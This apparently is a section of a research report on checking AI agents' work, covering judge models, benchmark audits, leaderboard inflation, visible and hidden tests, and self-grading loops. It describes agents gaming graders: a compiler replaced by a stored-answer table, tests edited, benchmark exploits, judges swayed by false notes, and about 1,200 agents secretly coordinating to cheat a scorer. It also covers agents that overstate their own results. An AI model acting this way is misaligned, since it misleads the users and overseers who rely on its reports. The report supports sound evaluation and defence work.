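Four rounds of content revisions brought no improvement. The sixth round changed only the order of the judge's output and produced the best result. Wahi's explanation is that when a judge gives the score first, it then writes reasons to justify that score.

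The numbers are too small to establish this. The final judge matched the reference rating on three more repositories than the original judge did, and each round was run only once. A model calibrated on human ratings had produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings, so for most repositories the experiment measured agreement between two models. Wahi acknowledges both limits. The results do suggest that adding detail to a judge's instructions does not reliably make it more accurate.

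The judge gave a robustness score of 4 out of 5 to a service that allocated memory in a loop and never released it, while the human expert gave it 1. The judge also described another program's error handling as defensive when the code silently discarded every error. In the second case, the judge's assessment addressed the relevant code but got its effect wrong, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

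In an early version of the system, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The software that read the judge's output could no longer parse it and substituted a 3 for every score. Because 3 was closer to the average human rating than many of the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken judge as an improvement.

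Wahi's later system is one of the few multi-agent examples in this area. One agent diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a judge called the Teacher reviews the draft. An orchestrator applies the change only if it passes the Teacher's review and a set of mechanical checks, which the Teacher cannot overrule. The orchestrator then reruns the evaluation and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate.

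Over roughly fifty rounds, that last step led the system to reverse six changes that the Teacher had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher had based its approval on the proposed text and had no way to observe what the text would do. In the one run with full usage records, the agents' exchange used about 15,000 tokens and the evaluation used about 45 million. This difference helps explain why developers are tempted to accept a judge's approval in place of a real trial.

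### Giving the judge evidence

The best argument for judges is that fixed rules also misclassify work, often because they cannot account for meaning. In October 2026, Arena, which runs the Agent Arena leaderboard, switched from rules to a judge model for detecting commands that failed because of the agent's own mistake. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the rules had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and had missed errors hidden by chained commands. Wahi reports a similar problem with a rule that compared the words in an agent's quotation with those in a reference. The rule rejected correct answers that left out standard introductory wording.

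Judges can also be too literal. One of Wahi's judges failed an agent for overlooking a stray semicolon in a contract, although the agent had correctly identified an illegal three-year term. But there may be no better automatic check than a model judge for questions such as whether a summary covers the important points.

Judges also tend to do better with evidence of the result than with an account of it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of grading 120 attempts at computer tasks against the same checklists. A program that read the state of each application matched the human verdict on 113, while a judge working from the agent's trace and screenshots matched it on 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items (97.3% to 92.2%), but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The judge sometimes saw only part of a terminal window and had to infer the rest. The comparison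 shows that partial evidence makes grading less accurate, although it also changes the grader from a model to a program.

Several recent designs try to supply the missing evidence:

- *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) instructs its completion judge to prefer a recorded action to the agent's claim, and gives it facts about the environment where a criterion depends on them.
- In *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge can ask a second model to inspect the live environment. That model's instructions forbid it to finish or repair the work, since doing so would change the result under inspection.
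- *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) turns an agent's claims into a list of things that must be true, runs checks on them and stores the results with the verdict. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, it was more accurate than the best conventional judge in the comparison.

Judges can abandon correct verdicts even when they have access to the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the full transcript and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. They recorded each judge's verdict under normal conditions, then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The added sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

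In one example, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge queried the database, found all 200 rows and passed the work. When the false note was in its prompt, it found the same 200 rows but failed the work. According to a panel of models that compared the transcripts, the two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note in 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented supporting evidence.

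Pipelines often produce notes like this by passing an earlier reviewer's verdict along with the work. Brown and colleagues found that a note had the most influence when it cited a domain expert and the least when it cited another judge model, but even then it shifted the verdict substantially. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. False claims of success overturned more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which is the set most similar to the work of a pipeline of coding agents.

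The most effective remedy was a one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable. With the warning, the note overturned 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of the wrong ones instead of 30%. At these rates, the warning helps overall if the judge alone is right more than about 58% of the time. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, contradictory notes lower accuracy to about 72% without the warning and 78% with it.

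Requiring the judge to cite specific evidence for each criterion lowered harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other kinds. None of the four remedies they tested withheld the note until the judge had recorded its own verdict, although a pipeline could do this without changing the judge.

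## Benchmark scores and leaderboards used to choose agents

A leaderboard rank is also a completion signal, and an error in it can affect every job the agent then receives, whereas a judge's mistake affects one piece of work. If the owner of the invoice shop hires the coding agent at the top of a leaderboard, the owner is relying on the rank instead of evidence that this agent finishes its tasks. A routing program, which sends each task to the agent with the best recorded results, would repeat that choice for every task.

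Most of the evidence concerns people choosing models. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), a notice from the makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, says that the leaderboard can help users see which agents may be worth adopting. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) says that engineers use such scores to pick the model they deploy. The same errors would probably mislead a routing program that reads the same scores, though this is an inference. The program might do worse than a person, because it would miss a note that a score is in dispute unless someone had built it to look for one.

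### High scores without any work

A benchmark score is only as good as the grader that produces it. In May 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested how easily an agent could get past these graders. Their paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores an agent, then searches for design flaws, and finally builds an entry that exploits them. The entry must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

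BenchJack's entries got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover them all.

The audit found 219 flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change the conditions of its own test.
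- The reference answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader runs code that the agent supplied.
- A judge model can mistake text in the agent's work for instructions.
- The grader accepts answers that match only loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts output that the agent could have altered.
- The agent has permissions that it does not need.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how unreliable it is, because most flaws affected either one task or every task. A benchmark could have dozens of single-task flaws and still give roughly correct scores, while one flaw that affects every task could make its scores meaningless.

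The researchers then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, which already separated the agent from the grader fairly well. After up to three rounds of repairs and new searches, fewer than 10% of tasks on each of the four were exploitable. BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks on OSWorld or WebArena, though a different auditor might still find a way. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that run the agent and the grader in the same process need to be redesigned.

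The same researcher had led a separate audit of eight benchmarks, which the same university published in April 2026. Buntz reports scores of 100% or nearly 100% on six of them, about 98% on the assistant benchmark GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld, again with no task solved. The two audits overlap, so their results should not be added together.

### What audits of real runs found

Both Berkeley audits show what a benchmark permits, whereas *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examines what agents did in 3,810 real runs that five benchmarks had marked as passed. The researchers used judge models to check each run for violations. A violation required evidence of a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. As a check, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. They agreed on 31,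 and the judges' labels matched theirs on all 31, but this comparison leaves out the eight harder cases on which the two researchers disagreed.

On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the researchers compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed. Violations occurred on 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell in the newest models. Many of the violations involved a reference solution that the benchmark had left in the project's version history.

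| Model | Tasks passed in the comparison | With at least one violation | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, which makes it look worse if only passes are counted, but Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13. The comparison does not show which model passes more of the whole benchmark, because it includes only tasks that the older models had passed, so the newer one could not do better. The researchers also did not equalise the models' access to the network or the version history, so some of the changes between generations may come from the test conditions.

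The frequency of these violations varies by benchmark. Luo and colleagues report rates of about 1% to 13% for recent models on Terminal-Bench. The US standards agency NIST looked for cases where agents had found solutions online to Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, and identified three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it tested.

Repairing a benchmark after such a discovery takes more than blocking the method an agent used. In one of three repairs that Luo and colleagues describe, the fix blocked the recorded exploit, but an agent could still reach the protected information by another route. They therefore ran new attempts on each repaired task and audited any passes by the original standard. None of the attempts on the final versions reached the protected information. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, an AI developer's account of an inflated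 score for its own model, describes a similar problem. After removing the reference solution from the version history, the company found further cheating, some of which it could not prevent by patching the benchmark.

People can inflate a score too. In an update on the integrity of its leaderboard, Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking, in which the model exploits a loophole, from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. The update names several entries:

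- OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, first ran with altered time limits. OpenBlock said it had not known that this was against the rules. It reran the agent with the correct limits, and OB-1 returned to first place.
- OB-1 later contained stored solutions. Terminal-Bench removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, received the tests for each task during set-up. QuantFlow called this an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.
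- ForgeCode's agent retrieved solutions from the internet in several runs and included them in its own notes. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero.

In the first case, the rank was correct even though the evidence for it was not. Terminal-Bench now requires the full record of every passing run and uses an agent judge to look for reward hacking, and submitters can challenge the findings. These rules make a rank easier to check, but the judge can presumably make the same kinds of mistakes as other judge models.

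Benchmarks also mark some finished work as failed. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as tests that did not fully match the instructions. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but left their order almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). A program that compared one agent's old score with another's new one could therefore choose the wrong agent. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show whether a change requires new runs, new grading of existing runs or neither.

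The most reassuring audit comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks from the company Mercor. The researchers ran fourteen models eight times on each task, for a total of 2,912 runs. Judge models checked every run for attempts to earn points without doing the intended work, and people reviewed each case included in the count. They found attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Thirty of those had already scored zero, and the researchers set the other eight to zero. This lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points and didn't change the rankings.

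That result differs sharply from the 73% on SWE-bench Pro. Part of the gap comes from how the figures are calculated. OWE-Bench's is a share of all runs, while SWE-bench Pro's is the share of passed tasks with at least one violation. OWE-Bench also tested different, mostly newer models. But it gave agents much less to exploit. Its grader runs in isolation on cases that the agent cannot inspect, and before accepting a task, the developers tested it by showing agents the grader's code and telling them to raise their scores without doing the work. In the real runs, every attempt to tamper with the grader failed. The audit is good evidence that a carefully built leaderboard can withstand some cheating, but it does not show that other leaderboards do.

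Agents that cannot see the scorer may put their effort into finding out how it works. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a security evaluation called ExploitGym coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and many joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators inferred that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer was implemented. The incident is direct evidence that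 agents in a multi-agent system can pool what they learn about a scorer. However, it is a single incident in an evaluation of security skills, where searching for weaknesses is closer to the assigned task than in ordinary software work.

### The best of ten equal entries

Choosing which score to publish can inflate an agent's rank even when every score is measured honestly. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of an agent and publishes only the highest score. Each measured score is the true score plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points.

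That score stays below some value x only if all ten do, which has the probability

Φ(x/10)¹⁰

where x is measured from the true score, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting this expression to one half gives Φ(x/10) = 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.933, so x is about 15. The published score is therefore as likely as not to be at least 15 points too high. Its average excess is 15.4 points.

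| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

All these figures are proportional to the measurement error, so they would halve if the error were 5 points instead of 10. The excess grows slowly after the first few versions, but ten versions are enough to reverse a ranking. If a rival submits a single agent that is truly 10 points better, the highest-scoring of the ten versions will rank above it about two times in three.

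*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. The study found that some developers could test many private versions of their models at once without having to publish them all. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and therefore an interest in how developers are treated there.

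The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to measure the effect. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, pointed out in its published response to the study that the error margins of the two scores overlap. The margins are about 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11 if they are 95% intervals. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who can publish the higher of two such scores still benefits from this random variation.

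The dispute is over the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, so neither number is reliable. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that makes the same case as Arena's reply, argues that the result depends on how much variation the simulation assumes, and that the simulation mixes measurement error with real differences between versions. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the table above, that matches a measurement error of about 5 points, which is plausible for a model with that many votes.

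Arena also argues that the bias shrinks as users cast new votes, because those votes played no part in the selection. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to label the model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. If the score weights all votes equally and 3,000 of them predate the release, about 60% of the excess, or 7 of the 11 points, would remain when Arena removed the label. A fixed benchmark receives no new votes, so the whole excess remains until someone runs the agent again.

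Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. Simon Willison objected on his blog that this does not address the problem, because the developer can choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

Developers rarely test identical versions of a model, so part of the score difference they select for is real. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena considers helping developers find their best model a benefit of testing. But the version that is better for Arena's users may not be better at other work. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more data from the leaderboard raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark scored by a judge model, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard,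 a fixed set of 500 prompts without human votes, does not represent its leaderboard.

### One set of runs, several results

METR's (2026) estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR tested the model in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

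| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same runs of the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond the longest task. The magazine R&D World explains that the middle estimate is so uncertain because leaving out the cheating runs removed the data for several of the long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

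For choosing an agent, the first rule makes the most sense, because a task on which the agent cheated is still unfinished when the next agent receives it. The rule may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, since it might have completed some of those tasks honestly. The choice of rule also affects the ranking. Transformer puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but counting the cheating as success would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of that model. A routing program that stored only the final number could not determine which rule produced it.

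OWE-Bench shows how the choice of test cases can change a ranking without any cheating. Its agents can test their work on a set of provided cases, but they are scored on hidden ones. Where the researchers could compare the two, the work scored an average of 18 points higher on the provided cases. Ranking the models by the provided cases would leave their order nearly unchanged, but Gemini 4 Argon, which fitted its work unusually closely to those cases, would rise from eighth place to fifth. Asking the agents for their scores would not have corrected the error, because all fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores when given the log of each run, by an average of 21 points.

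The time limit also affects which agent ranks higher. With up to an eighth of the full time, or one hour on a typical eight-hour task, GPT-6 Astra scored 5 to 7 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. With the full time, Fable 5.2 led by 10 points. The published ranking uses the full limit, so someone who relied on it to choose an agent for one-hour jobs would probably have picked the wrong one.

Small differences in rank may be meaningless. GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol fourth with 41.2%, but their error margins overlap widely, and Astra cost about $235 per attempt against $52 for Sol. If Cole and colleagues had ranked the models by their best attempt at each task instead of their average, Claude Opus 5.5 would have come second, a tenth of a point ahead of Astra. Scores based on best attempts are also 14 to 18 points higher than average scores for the top seven models.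 Users should expect the average score from a pipeline that runs an agent once, and the pipeline cannot pick the best of eight attempts as the benchmark does, because that requires the hidden scores.

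## Tests, status markers and loops that let work through a pipeline

Gates inside the pipeline determine whether each piece of an agent's work moves on. Common gates check a completion marker, the results of tool calls, a set of tests, or a reviewer's approval to merge a change into the main code. Each checks something real, but usually narrower than whether the task is done.

| A pass at this gate | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
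|---|---|---|
| Completion marker | The agent declared the task finished in the expected form | Whether the work exists |
| Successful tool call | Another system carried out the agent's request | Whether it was the right request, and whether the task needed others |
| Visible tests | The work gives the expected results in the tested cases | How the work behaves in other cases |
| Approval before merging | Someone with the authority to approve the change did so | Whether that person understood the change |

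### Completion markers

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar distinguish between a coordination contract, in which a program coordinating agents guarantees that the agent followed the agreed procedure and reached a declared end state, and a verification contract, in which it guarantees that the output is correct. The typical completion rule they sketch accepts the work if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed its declaration at least twice. All three conditions concern procedure, so an agent could meet them without running a test or writing code that compiles.

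The repeated confirmation comes from the same agent, so it is not an independent check. When Wang and colleagues questioned models about their wrong "completed" tags, the models confirmed them, so asking twice may add very little.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on a set of 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One of the models submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had resolved the task in only 44% of them. A gate that treated submission as completion would have accepted all of this model's work, including the 56% that left the task unresolved.

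A marker is still useful because an orchestrator has to know when an agent has stopped. Romanchuk and Bondar do not consider the coordination contract a defect. In their account, the failure begins when a later stage treats it as a verification contract.

### Successful tool calls

The record of an agent's tool calls is better evidence of completion than a status marker, because the responses in it come from another system. But the record can show a successful refund even if the agent refunded the wrong order, or refunded the right one and didn't cancel the delivery.

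Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested this with ThinkingBox, an environment that researchers at Microsoft and several universities built for business tasks. It has 507 workflows in areas such as online retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. An agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up company policy and uses tools that change a database. A program then checks the final database for missing or unwanted changes. Thirty tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message. A run passes only if it meets every condition, whatever steps the agent took.

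Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models by their main problem. On average, 10.3% of a model's failures were "wrong state updates", in which a tool call successfully changed the database but did not leave it as the task required. The agent might have changed the wrong record, for example, and still reported success. In another 79.9%, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search. Some of these agents carried on as if the action had worked. A gate that checked the log for errors could catch many such runs, but it would also stop agents that had met an error and dealt with it.

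The wrong-state problem occurred in about 22% of all runs for o3-pro, but less than 1% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of its failures in this group. They are minimums, because each failed run has only one label and a run labelled as a tool error may also have changed the wrong record.

A single passed run is also weak evidence that an agent will complete the same workflow the next time, when it may be running unsupervised. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of workflows but all 20 times on only 11%. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the comparison, passed 66.5% of runs on average and succeeded every time on 47.5% of workflows. All these runs used single agents, but a downstream agent that reads a log of successful calls would know no more about the state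 of the database than the single agents did.

### Tests the agent can see

A software test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so a pass is direct evidence about the tested case. Many teams use continuous integration (CI), which automatically checks each proposed change. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, CI usually checks that the code builds, follows the style rules and passes the existing tests. It does not check whether those tests are sufficient or whether the change does what its owner intended.

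*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests can miss. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which exercise one feature each. An average of 93 held-out tests per task combine these features as a real user would. The held-out tests are designed to require nothing beyond the specification. The paper calls the difference between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests the "reward hacking gap".

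Almost every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so the visible score was little help in telling which programs worked. With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three methods for searching through candidate programs. The causes can be very different from case to case.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
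| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database whose features work only separately | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler written by Claude under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, it worked out the correct output of each visible test program in advance and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This new "compiler" recognised a test program and returned the stored output. The search program around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score, which was the table. An agent waiting for a compiler would have received one that could not compile any new program, even though a partly working one existed.

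Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked alone but not together. In the database example, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping results each passed its own tests. A query that used both failed because the grouping code could not find columns that came from the join. Zhao and colleagues include this in the reward hacking gap, although they say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests. "Unfinished work" seems a fairer description of this part of the gap, but the next stage receives a false pass either way.

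The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. But size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap on a particular task.

When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They suggest that such tests help an agent that could have done the work but lacked the signal, and do little where combining the features is itself hard. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so its improvement depends on very few of them.

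The supervised compiler had passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. Nearly all its failures on held-out tests involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The suite tests only valid programs, so neither the developers nor the agents had a failing test to alert them. A large gap in test coverage can therefore persist despite careful supervision and many passed tests. This case is close to the multi-agent setting, since Anthropic's account of the project describes a team of Claude agents working in parallel.

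### Tests the agent cannot see or change

A pass on ordinary tests does not show whether the agent met the specification or only fitted the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes tests so that they contradict the specification. A correct program must then fail, so a pass is evidence that the agent broke the specification. The agents had instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

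The main set contains 349 repair tasks in real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of them when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On a set of self-contained programming problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

These results date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Luo and colleagues found fewer violations in the newest models, so the rates probably do not describe current agents. The comparison of defences may hold up better. Most of its figures come from the repair tasks with contradictory tests.

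| Defence | Effect on passing impossible tasks | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Falls to nearly zero | Performance drops |
| Make the tests read-only | Prevents edits to tests, but not other shortcuts | Better than with hidden tests |
| Allow one submission instead of several | Average falls from 38% to 33% | Pass rate falls from 83% to 80% |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a human | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Small drop |
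| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5 falls from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | No significant change on the self-contained problems |

Read-only tests have few drawbacks and are most useful against models that edit tests, as Claude Opus 4.1 mostly did. The option to stop worked well for the two OpenAI models, perhaps because it let the agent end the task without passing the tests. A pipeline can offer the same option only if the orchestrator accepts "this cannot be done as specified" as a valid result. If the orchestrator treats that answer as a failure and retries, it favours agents that find shortcuts.

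Hidden tests are the strongest defence in the table, but they also deprive honest agents of feedback. A reasonable solution may then fail on a detail the agent could easily have corrected. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only, depending on what is feasible.

A pipeline can also combine a test the agent can access with one it cannot. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) give the agent a scorer in its own workspace, which it can read and sometimes edit. A separate evaluator in an isolated container recomputes the result on data the agent cannot reach. The agent still gets feedback from its own scorer, and a large difference between the two scores is a reason to inspect the work.

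The main drawback is the work of writing a second set of tests. SpecBench needed 2,783 held-out tests in addition to 1,779 visible ones. Someone other than the coding agent has to write the held-out tests, and they must follow from the specification. Otherwise, the gate will reject good work for missing requirements that nobody stated.

Repeated use can also reveal what hidden tests contain. Suppose a hidden suite consists of ten yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing about the subject can resubmit its answers. If the gate reports the result for each question, the agent needs at most two submissions to get everything right. If it reports only the number of correct answers, the agent needs at most eleven. If it reports only whether all ten are correct, the agent may need as many as 1,024. Software tests usually have more than two possible outputs, so guessing takes longer, but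 detailed feedback still reveals the expected answers faster than a single pass-or-fail result.

This can happen without any attempt to cheat. If a search program keeps whichever version does best on the hidden tests, those tests become its target, just as the visible tests were in the compiler run. Developers can limit the number of submissions, replace tests after use, or reserve another set for one final check. Each of these increases the resources needed to run the gate, and the final set is no longer an independent check once developers make further changes based on its result.

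### Review before merging

Many teams require a person to approve each change before it is merged into the main code. According to Romanchuk and Bondar, when agents produce changes faster than anyone can examine them, approval may prove only that the person had the authority to give it.

Whether a reviewer can examine every change depends on the rate at which changes arrive, G, and the rate at which the reviewer can understand them, H. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day and needs half an hour to understand a change, so that H is 12 a day. If agents produce 12 changes a day, the reviewer can examine all of them. If they produce 60, the reviewer has six minutes for each and will probably look at whether the automatic checks passed. The reviewer still clicks "approve", and the system records the same event as it would after half an hour of reading, so a release agent that waits for that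 approval cannot tell how carefully the change was reviewed.

Romanchuk and Bondar call the result a "responsibility vacuum", in which a decision is made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They argue that adding automatic checks makes this worse, because each check gives the reviewer another quick signal but no more time, and the reviewer spends less of that time on the code. Reviewers who get used to working this way also become less able to reconstruct what a change does.

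The paper's argument does not rest on measurements of actual reviews. Part of it follows from the definitions, since nobody can both approve and understand a change that nobody has time to understand. But the claim that more checks lead reviewers to read less code is a prediction about behaviour. The paper supports it with general research on how people rely on automated cues, but reports no test of it. A researcher could test it by giving reviewers the same changes with either few or many passed checks and counting the planted defects they find.

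The claim that review stops working altogether above some threshold is also questionable. The reviewer with 60 changes could read the 12 riskiest properly and leave the others unread. This would preserve some real verification, but the system would have to be able to record "not examined" and the organisation would have to accept it. Romanchuk and Bondar rule this out by assuming that every change needs an individual approval. Even if extra checks reduce understanding, they may catch enough defects to make the software better. Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automatic checks find errors, but their paper is about who can answer for a change.

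According to the paper, every solution involves a trade-off. An organisation can limit how much its agents produce, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or openly let the software deploy changes and accept liability for the results. Limiting output keeps each approval meaningful but gives up much of the speed that led the organisation to use agents.

A review can also fail because nothing depends on its result. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject a change that remains deployable, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. If the shop's release agent reads only the test status, a reviewer's objection to the invoice feature has no effect. A team can easily find out which kind of review its pipeline has by rejecting a harmless change and seeing whether it is released anyway.

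### Loops that grade themselves

In a long-running loop, an agent makes a change, the change is kept or discarded, and the next cycle starts from the result. If the agent itself decides whether to keep the change, the loop can record steady progress while the work gets worse. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* by asking an agent to improve a web app's sign-up pages. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up.

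The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, testing each in three runs of six cycles. The app started with about 33 sign-ups. The figures are averages over the runs.

| Who decides | Changes kept, out of 6 | Changes without improvement that it kept | Improvements that it rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 100% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
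| A stronger judge model that reads the files | 3.0 | 40% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 2.7 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. When the loop relied on the agent's claims to decide what to keep, it kept everything and ended 19% below its best version.

In one run, the agent's first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added user testimonials and other common marketing features, and sign-ups fell to 91. The later changes sounded as sensible as the earlier ones. The loop required a change in every cycle, so the agent kept making them after the obvious improvements had run out, and each one was recorded as progress.

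The judge model did better but still made both false accepts and false rejects. It read the complete files and its own earlier verdicts, and it was told that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. But nothing in the files showed how strongly users would respond to a given change. When Park and Choi replaced the goal with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words, the same judge made no false accepts. The agent's own verdicts were still wrong in half the cycles it accepted, so self-grading failed on both tasks. A judge can therefore be a good gate for a loop when the files it reads contain the evidence of success.

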